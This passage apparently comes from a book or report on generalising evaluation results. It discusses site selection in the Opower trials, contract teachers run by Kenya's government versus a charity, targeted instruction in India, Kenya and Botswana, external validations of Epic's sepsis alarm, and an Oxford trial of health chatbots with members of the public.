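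Adjusting for the women's age and education and their husbands' education reduced the prediction errors somewhat, but adjusting for national characteristics, such as income per head and the share of women in work, reduced them much more. The researchers also predicted how having two children of the same sex affects whether the mother works, and there the individual data hardly helped. Opower's household records failed in much the same way. Anyone who wants to apply a result in a new place should therefore record the characteristics of the places as well as those of the people.

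Dehejia and colleagues also predicted each year's census results in date order, using the earlier census that their model judged the best match. Until about 1985, when 54 samples had accumulated, the errors ranged from −5 to +8 percentage points. Afterwards they stayed between −3 and +2. They conclude that extrapolation became reliable after about fifty samples, although an error of 2 or 3 points is still large compared with an average effect of 4. *Local Instruments, Global Extrapolation* (Bisbee, Dehejia and colleagues, 2015) found something similar for a related estimate, the effect of a further child on the mother's work. Predictions were reasonably accurate when there were many samples, and more accurate when the settings were more alike.

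Other programmes may need more than fifty sites. Opower's utilities joined for reasons related to the effect, but governments hold censuses for reasons unrelated to whether parents want children of both sexes, so there is little reason to expect the early census samples to show larger effects than the later ones. Even with more than 100 samples and about 10 million women, the prediction intervals for a new country were often too wide to show whether the effect there was above zero. As with Opower's households, including more women from the same countries would not have narrowed the intervals much. Doing so would have required better information about why countries differ.

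### Drawing sites instead of accepting volunteers

The average effect across all 111 trials was 1.31 percent. The average of ten randomly drawn sites would typically be off by about 0.13 percentage points, while the average of the first ten volunteers was off by nearly 0.4. The error shrank only slowly as more sites volunteered. The last 46 sites, which started after January 2012, averaged 1.05 percent, so the first 65 must have averaged about 1.49. That is about 0.18 points too high, a larger error than ten randomly drawn sites would usually give. Allcott found that adjusting for the utilities' characteristics improved the estimate from volunteers only when there were more than about 25 volunteer sites, and random sampling still did better.

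Random sampling corrects the average, but the prediction interval for a utility outside the sample would still extend almost a percentage point in each direction. Opower and its first partners had good reason to begin where they did, because starting with the most responsive customers saves the most electricity for each dollar spent. The mistake is to treat the results as typical, and the same mistake has had higher stakes in medicine. In the 1990s, two large trials of an operation to clear the main artery in the neck admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The trials went well and use of the operation nearly doubled, but death rates were higher at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better on drugs.

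The main practical obstacle is that sites can refuse. The planners of the job-training study with 270 people per site had hoped to draw sites at random within groups defined by size, region and quality, but only 16 of the 200 sites they approached agreed. A funder can avoid this by making participation a condition of funding. An evaluator without that power can put extra effort into recruiting the most reluctant sites, since another willing site adds little information about the ones that refused.

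If there is money for only one or two sites, choosing them at random is a poor method. Dehejia and colleagues found that a single site best predicted results at the others when its recorded characteristics were closest to theirs. In their data, this site was the United States in 1980, and the best second choice was Chile in 1982. They recommend that evaluators who already have results from typical places test next in the places least like those, where the existing evidence is weakest.

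An AI company that wants to know how well a safety filter works across its own products can pick ten products at random from a complete list and require their teams to take part. A company that sells the filter to outside operators can, like Opower, test it only with those that sign up, and it should expect the filter to do less, or at least something different, for operators that sign up later.

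## Contract teachers and targeted instruction: who delivers the programme

Opower supplied the letters in all of its trials, so the question of whether they would work as well if another organisation sent them did not arise. It does arise for many social programmes, because a charity or a team of researchers runs the trial and a government then takes over. Expecting the same effect after the handover means assuming that the effect does not depend on who runs the programme. Researchers in Kenya tested that assumption by randomly assigning schools to a programme run by either a charity or the government.

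### One contract, two employers

Kenya's Ministry of Education was short of 61,000 civil-service teachers in early 2011. Civil-service teachers earned $261 a month on average and got their jobs mainly by waiting in a queue. Contract teachers cost much less and, in principle, keep their jobs only if they perform well. Trials in western Kenya and the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had found that contract teachers raised test scores, and in 2009 the Kenyan government announced a plan to hire them nationwide.

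Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues built a randomised trial into the pilot phase, reported in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (2018). They sampled 192 government primary schools with large classes, in all eight provinces, and divided them at random into three groups of 64. One group got no extra teacher. The ministry ran the scheme in the second group, and World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity, ran it in the third. Each school in those two groups received money to employ one contract teacher for 17 months from June 2010. The contracts and timetable were the same under both employers, and the same team tested pupils in mathematics and English before and after.

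With an adjustment for the schools' earlier scores, a contract teacher raised test scores by 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools and by 0.02 in the government's. Without the adjustment, the effects were 0.15 and 0.12, because the government's schools happened to start with higher scores. Adjusting for such an imbalance is normal practice, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had tampered with the random draw. But the adjusted gap of 0.16 has a standard error of 0.095, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.35. A second method, which compares each school with itself over time, puts the gap at 0.20, with an interval that starts just above zero. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

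The ministry did hire contract teachers. In both groups, nearly nine in ten schools employed one at some point, for an average of 11.6 months under the government and 13.0 under the charity. The two groups placed the teachers in the right grades about equally often. The government's teachers were more likely to be friends or relatives of existing staff or school committee members, but this had no clear relation to pupils' progress.

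Bold and colleagues emphasise a political explanation most. In October 2010, four months into the trial, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The teachers' union sued and went on strike, and in September 2011 the government gave all 18,000 permanent posts. The settlement did not cover the teachers in the trial, but those working for the government may have expected it to, and someone who expects a permanent job has less reason to worry about losing a temporary one. About 38 percent of the government's teachers in the trial said the union had represented their interests, compared with 15 percent of the charity's. In the government's schools, the effect on test scores was 0.26 to 0.29 lower where the teacher had contact with the union or worked alongside one of the 18,000. The charity's schools showed no such pattern. The researchers estimate that the political backlash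 accounts for roughly half of the gap.

The two employers also differed in pay delays and monitoring. Both offered the same salaries, but the ministry paid them three months late on average and the charity two months late. Each additional month of delay was associated with a loss of 0.057 standard deviations, about a third of the gap. This calculation is separate from the one for politics, so the two shares can't be added. Monitors visited 96 percent of the charity's schools at least once, compared with 85 percent of the government's. All these explanations rest largely on interviews with 111 teachers after the trial. The trial did not randomly assign late pay or contact with the union, and a badly run school might have had both for some other reason.

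The Kenyan trial compares only one ministry with one charity. Vivalt (2019), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, looked for the same pattern in 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, from bed nets to microfinance. Programmes run by governments had effects about 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations smaller than the reference group. Those run by academics or charities were about 0.02 below it, which could be chance. In the published article of the same title, Vivalt (2020) reports that government programmes still did worse after she allowed for sample size. A comparison across studies can't rule out that governments take on harder places or different programmes. The Kenyan trial can, because it assigned schools to the ministry at random.

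### The effect of an offer and the effect of a lesson

Targeted instruction groups children by what they can already do instead of by age or grade. If the third-grade syllabus calls for division and only one child in ten is ready for it, most of the class can't follow the lesson. Pratham, an Indian education charity, developed the best-known version. Angrist and Meager note in *Implementation Matters* that reported effects of such programmes range from 0.07 to 0.78 standard deviations. Part of this spread is artificial, because the lower figure averages over all children whose schools were offered the programme, while the higher one covers only those who received it.

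In a hypothetical example, two towns each have 2,000 children and offer a reading class to 1,000 of them, chosen at random. In both towns the class adds 8 points to the score of a child who attends. In the first town 250 of the invited children attend, and in the second 750 do.

| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Invited children who attend | 25% | 75% |
| Average gain over all invited children | 2 points | 6 points |
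| Average gain over those who attend | 8 points | 8 points |

The gain over all invited children is the intention-to-treat effect. An evaluator can measure it directly by comparing the invited with the uninvited. The gain among those who attend is the treatment-on-the-treated effect. Comparing attenders with absentees would not measure it, because children who turn up may be keener or have more helpful parents. Instead the evaluator divides:

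treatment-on-the-treated effect = intention-to-treat effect / (share treated among the invited − share treated among the uninvited).

Dividing the average gain from being invited by the share of invited children who attended gives 2/0.25 in the first town and 6/0.75 in the second, or 8 points in both. This calculation is valid only if an invitation does nothing for a child who stays at home, and it doesn't measure how much the absentees would have gained from attending. The same formula would apply to a safety filter that engineers had connected to only a quarter of an AI product's messages.

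An official in a third town who expects half the children to attend can multiply 8 by 0.5 and forecast an average gain of 4 points. The forecast would have been 2 points if the official had copied the first town's result, or 6 if they had copied the second's.

### Eight trials of targeted instruction

Angrist and Meager obtained the records of about 73,500 pupils from eight trial arms in four Indian states and Kenya. They recalculated every effect as an average of reading and arithmetic scores. They measured take-up by whether teachers and pupils attended and whether classrooms had the materials, and it ranged from 8 to 90 percent. They then pooled the effects separately for programmes that used schoolteachers and those that used volunteers.

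The results are below. I² is the share of the variation between estimates that reflects real differences between trials instead of sampling noise.

| | Intention-to-treat: average | I² | Treatment-on-the-treated: average | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers (3 arms) | 0.07 | 0% | 0.21 | 0% |
| Volunteers (5 arms) | 0.24 | 96% | 0.76 | 0% |
| All eight arms | 0.19 | 95% | 0.54 | 79% |

The intention-to-treat effects of individual arms also differ tenfold, from 0.04 to 0.43. After Angrist and Meager account for take-up and who taught, they detect no remaining variation within either group. They conclude that these two factors explain most of the differences and that the effects of targeted instruction are highly generalisable.

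The table does not show that implementation explains 95 percent of the variation, because I² also falls when the estimates become noisier, and dividing by a small take-up rate makes them much noisier. In one early trial in Uttar Pradesh, only 8 percent of children attended, and the interval for the effect on those children runs from −0.26 to 1.20, which is compatible with a negative effect or a very large positive one. Across all eight arms, accounting for take-up raises the standard deviation of the true effects from about 0.14 to about 0.24, but the average effect nearly triples, so the spread is smaller relative to the average. Take-up alone explains only part of the variation, and most of the rest is the difference between volunteers and teachers.

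The volunteer results are still impressive. Excluding the trial with 8 percent attendance, the effects on children who received the lessons were 0.74, 0.76, 0.77 and 0.78, in three states over more than a decade. It is unclear why volunteers do so much better than teachers. Both groups taught the programme in Bihar in 2008, where the estimates were 0.77 for volunteers and 0.35 for teachers. This comparison holds the state and year constant, but it is only weak evidence that volunteers do better, because the interval for teachers runs from −0.16 to 0.86 and so includes the volunteer estimate.

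Angrist and Meager also fitted a Bayesian model that allows for uncertainty about take-up. The estimated average effect under full take-up is 0.42, with a standard deviation between sites of about 0.19. By the same reasoning as for the eleventh product, the effect at a new site could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.8, even before allowing for error in the average. Knowing that volunteers will teach raises the lower end to about 0.15, but a ministry deciding whether the programme is worth its cost would still face a fivefold range of possible effects.

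Take-up doesn't show whether anyone grouped the children by level. Data on fidelity, meaning adherence to the programme's core principles, exist for only three arms, where it ranged from 23 to 83 percent. From these data, the researchers estimate an effect of 0.85 under high fidelity, with an interval from 0.38 to 1.41. They had also left out some arms from the start, including one in the state of Uttarakhand, where monitors found that targeted instruction had not taken place. A ministry forecasting its own results should count such failures, as with Grand Rapids in Project Follow Through.

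Fidelity and effects might be correlated across places because some places favour both. To test whether fidelity itself matters, the researchers ran a new trial in Botswana with Youth Impact, a charity co-founded by Angrist that is expanding targeted instruction there with the government. The trial covered 1,069 pupils in 52 classes. The usual lessons grouped children by the hardest arithmetic operation they could do. In randomly chosen classes, these groups were also divided by how many digits a child could read, which cost a few cents extra.

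This finer grouping raised number recognition by 0.22 standard deviations after adjustment for earlier scores. The unadjusted estimate was similar, at 0.21, but too imprecise to rule out chance. Number recognition was also the skill used to regroup the children, and improving it need not improve addition or division. The trial shows that a small change in how a programme runs can probably matter where it already runs fairly well, but it doesn't show that the same would hold for the much larger gaps in fidelity between the earlier trials.

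### Does context defeat transfer?

The economist Lant Pritchett doubts that results of this kind travel well. With Justin Sandefur, one of the researchers on the Kenyan trial, he has argued that a rigorous estimate from somewhere else can be a worse guide than a cruder estimate from the place in question, because effects depend on local conditions and institutions. Angrist and Meager take a more hopeful view. In their model, the effect that a trial observes at site j is

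observed effectⱼ = mⱼ × θⱼ,

where θⱼ is the effect under full implementation and mⱼ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of implementation achieved. If the observed effect is zero, either the programme doesn't work there or nobody carried it out, and a trial that records only test scores can't tell which. Two sites with the same θ can therefore look as if context had defeated the programme when one of them merely ran it badly.

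The Kenyan evidence partly supports both sides. The programme lost little of its effect when it moved to new places. *Scaling Up What Works*, an earlier version of the Kenyan paper, stresses that the charity's teachers raised scores across diverse contexts. Bold and colleagues convert their result into a gain of about 0.25 standard deviations for each pupil taught by a contract teacher for a year. On the same scale, the earlier trials in western Kenya and India found gains of about 0.19 and 0.30. The three estimates are close given how different the settings were, though the conversion requires strong assumptions.

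But the effect nearly disappeared when the employer changed, and differences in take-up do not explain the drop. The charity's schools had a contract teacher for 76 percent of the 17 months, and the government's schools had one for 68 percent. Dividing the two effects by these shares gives 0.24 and 0.03, a slightly wider gap than before. The two programmes seem to have differed in whether teachers believed the contract would end and whether they got paid on time. Angrist and Meager could count these as part of m. A ministry could measure late pay, but it would struggle to know in advance what its teachers will believe once the union objects. And if m can include anything that turns out to weaken a programme, the claim that effects transfer once implementation is measured becomes true by definition.

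Vivalt's collection suggests that Pritchett is closer to the truth for development programmes in general. At the median, a result from one study correctly predicts the sign of the effect in a similar study only 67 percent of the time, and for microfinance the figure is barely better than chance. Sampling noise makes up just 9 percent of the observed variation. For each type of programme, she then looked for the one recorded characteristic that best explained the differences. Among 36 studies of cash payments conditional on school enrolment, that characteristic explained only about a fifth of the true variance in enrolment effects. Among nine studies of deworming, it explained two thirds of the variance in effects on weight, but with so few studies, the best of several characteristics will often seem to explain a lot. Many of the evaluations record little about implementation, so her results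 don't refute Angrist and Meager, but they show that a planner can do little with the information that usually exists.

Pritchett's alternative, a crude local estimate, can also be badly wrong, as the before-and-after comparison at Opower's first ten sites was. A government would do better to run a trial in its own schools with its own staff, as Kenya's ministry did.

### Fidelity or adaptation

In the Kenyan trial, the charity and the government got their best results from different versions of the contract, which suggests that a government may not do best by copying the original programme exactly. The researchers randomly varied the salary ($67 or $121 a month), whether the school committee or head office hired the teacher, and whether the committee was trained to supervise the teacher. The charity did best with high pay, training and hiring by the school, which raised scores by 0.81 standard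 deviations. The same combination raised them by only 0.11 under the government. The government did best with high pay, training and hiring by head office, which raised scores by 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the charity.

Each of those figures comes from just four schools, so the ranking could easily change in a larger trial. The idea behind it is still plausible, because a ministry already has offices that hire and pay teachers, and may do better by using them than by asking school committees to take over. The finer groups in Botswana, which Angrist and Meager describe as greater fidelity, can also be seen as a local adaptation, because they changed the standard lessons to serve the programme's main principle better.

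Adapting a programme can also remove the part that works. Training the school committees was slow and expensive, and the national scheme left it out. The version in the trial closest to the national scheme, with high pay and central hiring but no training, had an estimated effect of −0.25 in the government's schools, though with so few schools this can't be distinguished from zero. The researchers had designed these variations to help the ministry choose a contract for the whole country. But under political pressure, the ministry hired the 18,000 teachers a year before the final tests.

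## The Epic sepsis alarm in different hospitals

Kenya's ministry and World Vision ran the same contract in different ways. Software leaves less room for such differences, because a seller can send every buyer the same program. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm that hundreds of hospitals installed. The first version had fixed coefficients, so the same entries in a patient's record produced the same score everywhere. But the score picked out patients with sepsis much better at some hospitals than at others.

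Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection that keeps organs from working properly. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* cites an official estimate that one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, also occur in many other illnesses. Every 15 minutes, Epic's model uses the patient's record to compute a score from 0 to 100. In the first version, the data it used included any antibiotics that staff had ordered. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses, and for the first version Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

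### How to measure an alarm

The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect alarm 1. The AUC takes in every possible threshold, but the other common measures depend on the one in use. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis patients for whom the alarm goes off, and specificity is the share of other patients for whom it stays silent. Positive predictive value is the share of alerted patients who really have sepsis, which matters most to the nurse who has to respond:

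positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of all patients who have sepsis. Suppose an alarm has a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 90 percent in three hospitals, each with 1,000 patients.

| Prevalence | Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
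|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 120 | 72 | 88 | 45% |
| 4% | 40 | 24 | 96 | 20% |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 98 | 11% |

The alarm is equally good at recognising sepsis in all three hospitals, but staff in the first check about two patients for each real case and staff in the third check about nine. A hospital that knows its own prevalence could calculate this number in advance if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same across hospitals, but for the Epic model they did not.

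### The first validation, in Michigan

Epic's own tests of its sepsis model at three sites gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, whose patients Epic had not used to develop it. They found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 percent.

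With a threshold of 6, the alarm went off in 6,971 stays (18 percent). It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, two thirds of the total. The positive predictive value was therefore 12 percent, and even staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 843 patients, 183 did not get antibiotics in time. The alarm could most plausibly have helped this group, which made up one in 38 patients with an alert.

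Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study and objected to its choice of threshold. Another threshold would have meant fewer missed cases and more false alarms, or the reverse, but it could not have raised the AUC. Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to the moment when a clinician intervened. He said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients. The gap between the study's AUC of 0.63 and Epic's range therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change of definition.

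In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much timing alone can affect the alarm's measured accuracy. They calculated it three times for 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, leaving out more of the later scores each time.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
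| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before that point and before staff acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 percent of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the definition of sepsis. An alert after that point adds little, and because the model used antibiotics to compute its score, a high score partly reflected what doctors already suspected. When Kamran and colleagues counted only the scores from before staff acted, the alarm did no better than chance. Part of the drop came from having less data early in a stay, since the AUC of a simple model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Still, changing which scores were counted shifted the alarm's AUC by 0.40 at a single hospital, so a buyer who sees a figure of 0.87 needs to know which scores it includes.

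### Nine hospitals in one network

Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the first version across nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each hospital below from Lyons's team for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

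| Hospital | Patients with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |

The AUC at all nine hospitals was below the range Epic claimed, and at hospital A the alarm was only slightly better than chance. The average AUC is 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The confidence interval for the average is about 0.60 to 0.71, but the prediction interval for a tenth hospital is about 0.49 to 0.82, so the alarm there could be anywhere from useless to as good as Epic claimed. Sampling noise contributes almost nothing to this spread, because even the smallest hospital had about 34,000 encounters.

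The alarm did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases. But those hospitals have less sepsis, which lowers the alarm's positive predictive value.

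But a hospital can't reliably predict the alarm's accuracy from its own sepsis rate. The correlation between sepsis rate and AUC across the nine hospitals is −0.80, though hospitals A and B account for most of it. Among the other seven, the correlation is only about −0.2, and the alarm did much worse at hospital H than at hospital E, although E had more sepsis.

### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version of the alarm, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the new version. The new version triggered the alerts while the old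 one ran silently. To compare the sites, the researchers used the threshold at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60 percent.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

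Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, and this time the hospitals' results were about as good or better. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and the new version did better at all four sites. Comparing the new results with the 0.63 from 2021 would overstate the improvement, though. The 2026 study used a different definition of sepsis and included emergency patients who went home within hours, who are probably easier to tell apart from patients with sepsis.

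The new version also did fairly well before staff had acted, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. But false alarms remain a burden, since staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that will begin within 12 hours. The AUC is also much lower when an evaluation counts every score separately than when it takes each patient's highest score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports 0.62 by the first method and 0.86 by the second.

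The best site depends on the measure. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. With MetroHealth's specificity and Oregon's prevalence, about half of the alerts would have been correct. Thresholds didn't carry over between hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, the alarm would have caught fewer than 60 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases.

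Wong, Currey and colleagues attribute much of the variation to patient mix. At Emory and MetroHealth, most sepsis cases began in the emergency department, which suggests that patients were infected before they arrived. At Michigan and Oregon, both referral centres for complicated cases, most sepsis began later, and sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict.

Hospitals also differ in what they record and how quickly. The new version gives no reliable score in the first hour unless staff have a blood count, and the researchers excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis during that hour without one. These patients made up 10 percent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30 percent at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity from 60 percent to about 54 percent at Emory and 42 percent at Michigan. This count is harsh, since there is little to predict when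 a patient is already septic on arrival, but it is closer to what the hospital's staff would see.

Which cases count as sepsis depends on staff behaviour. Under Sepsis-3, the definition used in the 2026 study, a patient has a suspected infection only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics. A case that nobody recognised or treated therefore doesn't count as sepsis, and missing it doesn't lower the alarm's measured performance. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) compared three definitions and found that the new version did best under Sepsis-3, the definition Epic trained it on.

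### Validating once or repeatedly

A single external validation can still be very useful. The 2021 study covered one health system, but its main conclusion, that the alarm was less accurate than Epic's figures suggested, held at all nine hospitals in the later study. The comparison between the two versions also had the same result at every site. In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial published with the 2021 study, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) stressed the importance of external validation. An outside team can do it once, without relying on the seller or on each buyer's expertise. But validation at one hospital can't establish the alarm's accuracy or the right threshold at another.

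Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) state the opposing view in their title, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* adds that people may wrongly take the word "validated" as a sign that a model is approved for use. If accuracy varies between hospitals and drifts over time, each hospital needs to test the alarm on its own patients and later retest it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the original version in two county emergency departments and called for hospital-level validation. Patel and colleagues and Wong, Currey and colleagues also recommend local tests.

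Retesting an alarm that is already in use can overstate its accuracy, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help to classify the patient as septic. A hospital can avoid this bias in a first test by running the model silently before turning on the alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not test both versions silently because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. However, they found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the switch, which suggests that the bias was small.

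The other objection is cost. Habib and colleagues argue that health systems must support the data scientists who evaluate such models, and a small hospital may not employ any. It also has few cases to learn from. With 2,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 4 percent, it would have 80 cases. By a standard approximation, an AUC of about 0.65 estimated from them has a standard error of about 0.034, half the standard deviation between the nine hospitals. Even so, one year of the hospital's own data is a much better guide than a more precise average from elsewhere, because the correction that moved the worst of the ten products towards the average would give the hospital's own result a weight of about 0.8 and the average of other hospitals 0.2.

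Noticing a decline in the alarm's performance is harder, because two years' results at this hospital would have to differ by almost 0.1 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Annual retesting would therefore catch only a large drop. Small hospitals could reduce both problems by sharing an analyst and combining their results. The four health systems in the 2026 study did something similar. Each ran the same analysis on its own records, without sharing patient data.

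## Health advice chatbots and the people who use them

Epic's alarm goes to nurses and doctors, who can examine the patient before they act on it, but someone who asks a chatbot about a headache at home has to judge the answer alone. The large language models behind these chatbots get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, and developers often cite such scores as early evidence that a model is ready for clinical use. But how much a chatbot helps a patient also depends on what the patient tells it and what they do with the reply.

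### The models alone and with their users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run from the University of Oxford with 1,298 adults living in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student gets a sudden, very severe headache on a night out. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

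The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a control group or to one of three chatbots, which used the 2024 models GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to each model 60 times.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
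|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 340 | 343 | 314 | 301 |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model alone picks the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Chatbot mentions a relevant condition to the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions in a participant's answer (95% interval for the mean) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

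The models alone named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time on average, but people using them did so less than 34.5 percent of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47 percent of the control group did. The chatbots made people worse at this task, although anyone who had seen only the models' own scores would have expected them to help a great deal.

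Choosing what to do next matters more to a patient than naming the condition, and on this task the gap between the models alone and their users was much smaller. The models alone chose correctly 56.3 percent of the time and their users less than 44.2 percent, which was not detectably different from the control group. Llama 3 alone was not clearly better than the people using it. The drop from 95 to 34 percent in naming conditions therefore makes the models look better than they were, because they were poor at the more important task even without users. In all four groups, people tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had.

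### Where the information got lost

The fourth row of the table divides the loss into two parts. A relevant condition came up in only about 69 percent of conversations, compared with 95 percent when the model had the whole scenario, so users had often left out something important. Even when the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half of the users included one in their answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and in seven of those the user supplied more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

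Users had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 39 percent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Listing fewer conditions also gave users fewer chances to include a correct one, which partly explains why their final answers included a correct condition less often than the chatbots' suggestions did.

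The ranking of the models changes from stage to stage. Llama 3 named a relevant condition most often when tested alone, Command R+ mentioned one to its users most often, and GPT-4o's users named relevant conditions most often in their answers. The differences at the two later stages are small enough to be due to chance, but a buyer who chose Llama 3 for its 99 percent score would still have had no good reason to expect its users to do better than users of the other models.

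Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to break the gap into steps. Accuracy fell from 95 to 83 percent when they replaced the doctors' wording with single messages written by patients, and to 64 percent in conversations of several turns. The answers that people finally gave were 34 percent accurate. The researchers attribute the first 31 points of the drop to differences between the test questions and real conversations, which a better benchmark could reproduce. They attribute the other 30 to what people do with the advice, which no set of test questions can measure. How the 31 points divide between patwording and multiple turns depends on which change is made first, and the researchers warn that the numbers may not hold elsewhere.

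Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors helped by a language model did only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

The trial also tested two cheaper ways of predicting how well people would do with the models. The first was MedQA, a widely used set of questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers scored each model on the 236 questions about conditions that appeared in their scenarios. The models usually reached the 60 percent pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while the people using it scored below 20 percent on the scenario.

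The second was to replace each participant with another language model, which played the patient and talked to the chatbot. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3 percent of the time. Both rates are much higher than the human results, though at least for naming conditions they are closer than the models' own scores were. Simulated patients also varied far less than people did. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

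When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher on the course of action. The difference would have been 10 points if simulated patients were a perfect guide to which scenarios people find hard. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores. With only ten scenarios per model, however, a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. These results also compare scenarios, whereas a developer often wants to know which of two models will serve patients better. Three models are too few to show whether exam scores or simulated patients can predict that.

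### Would newer models do better?

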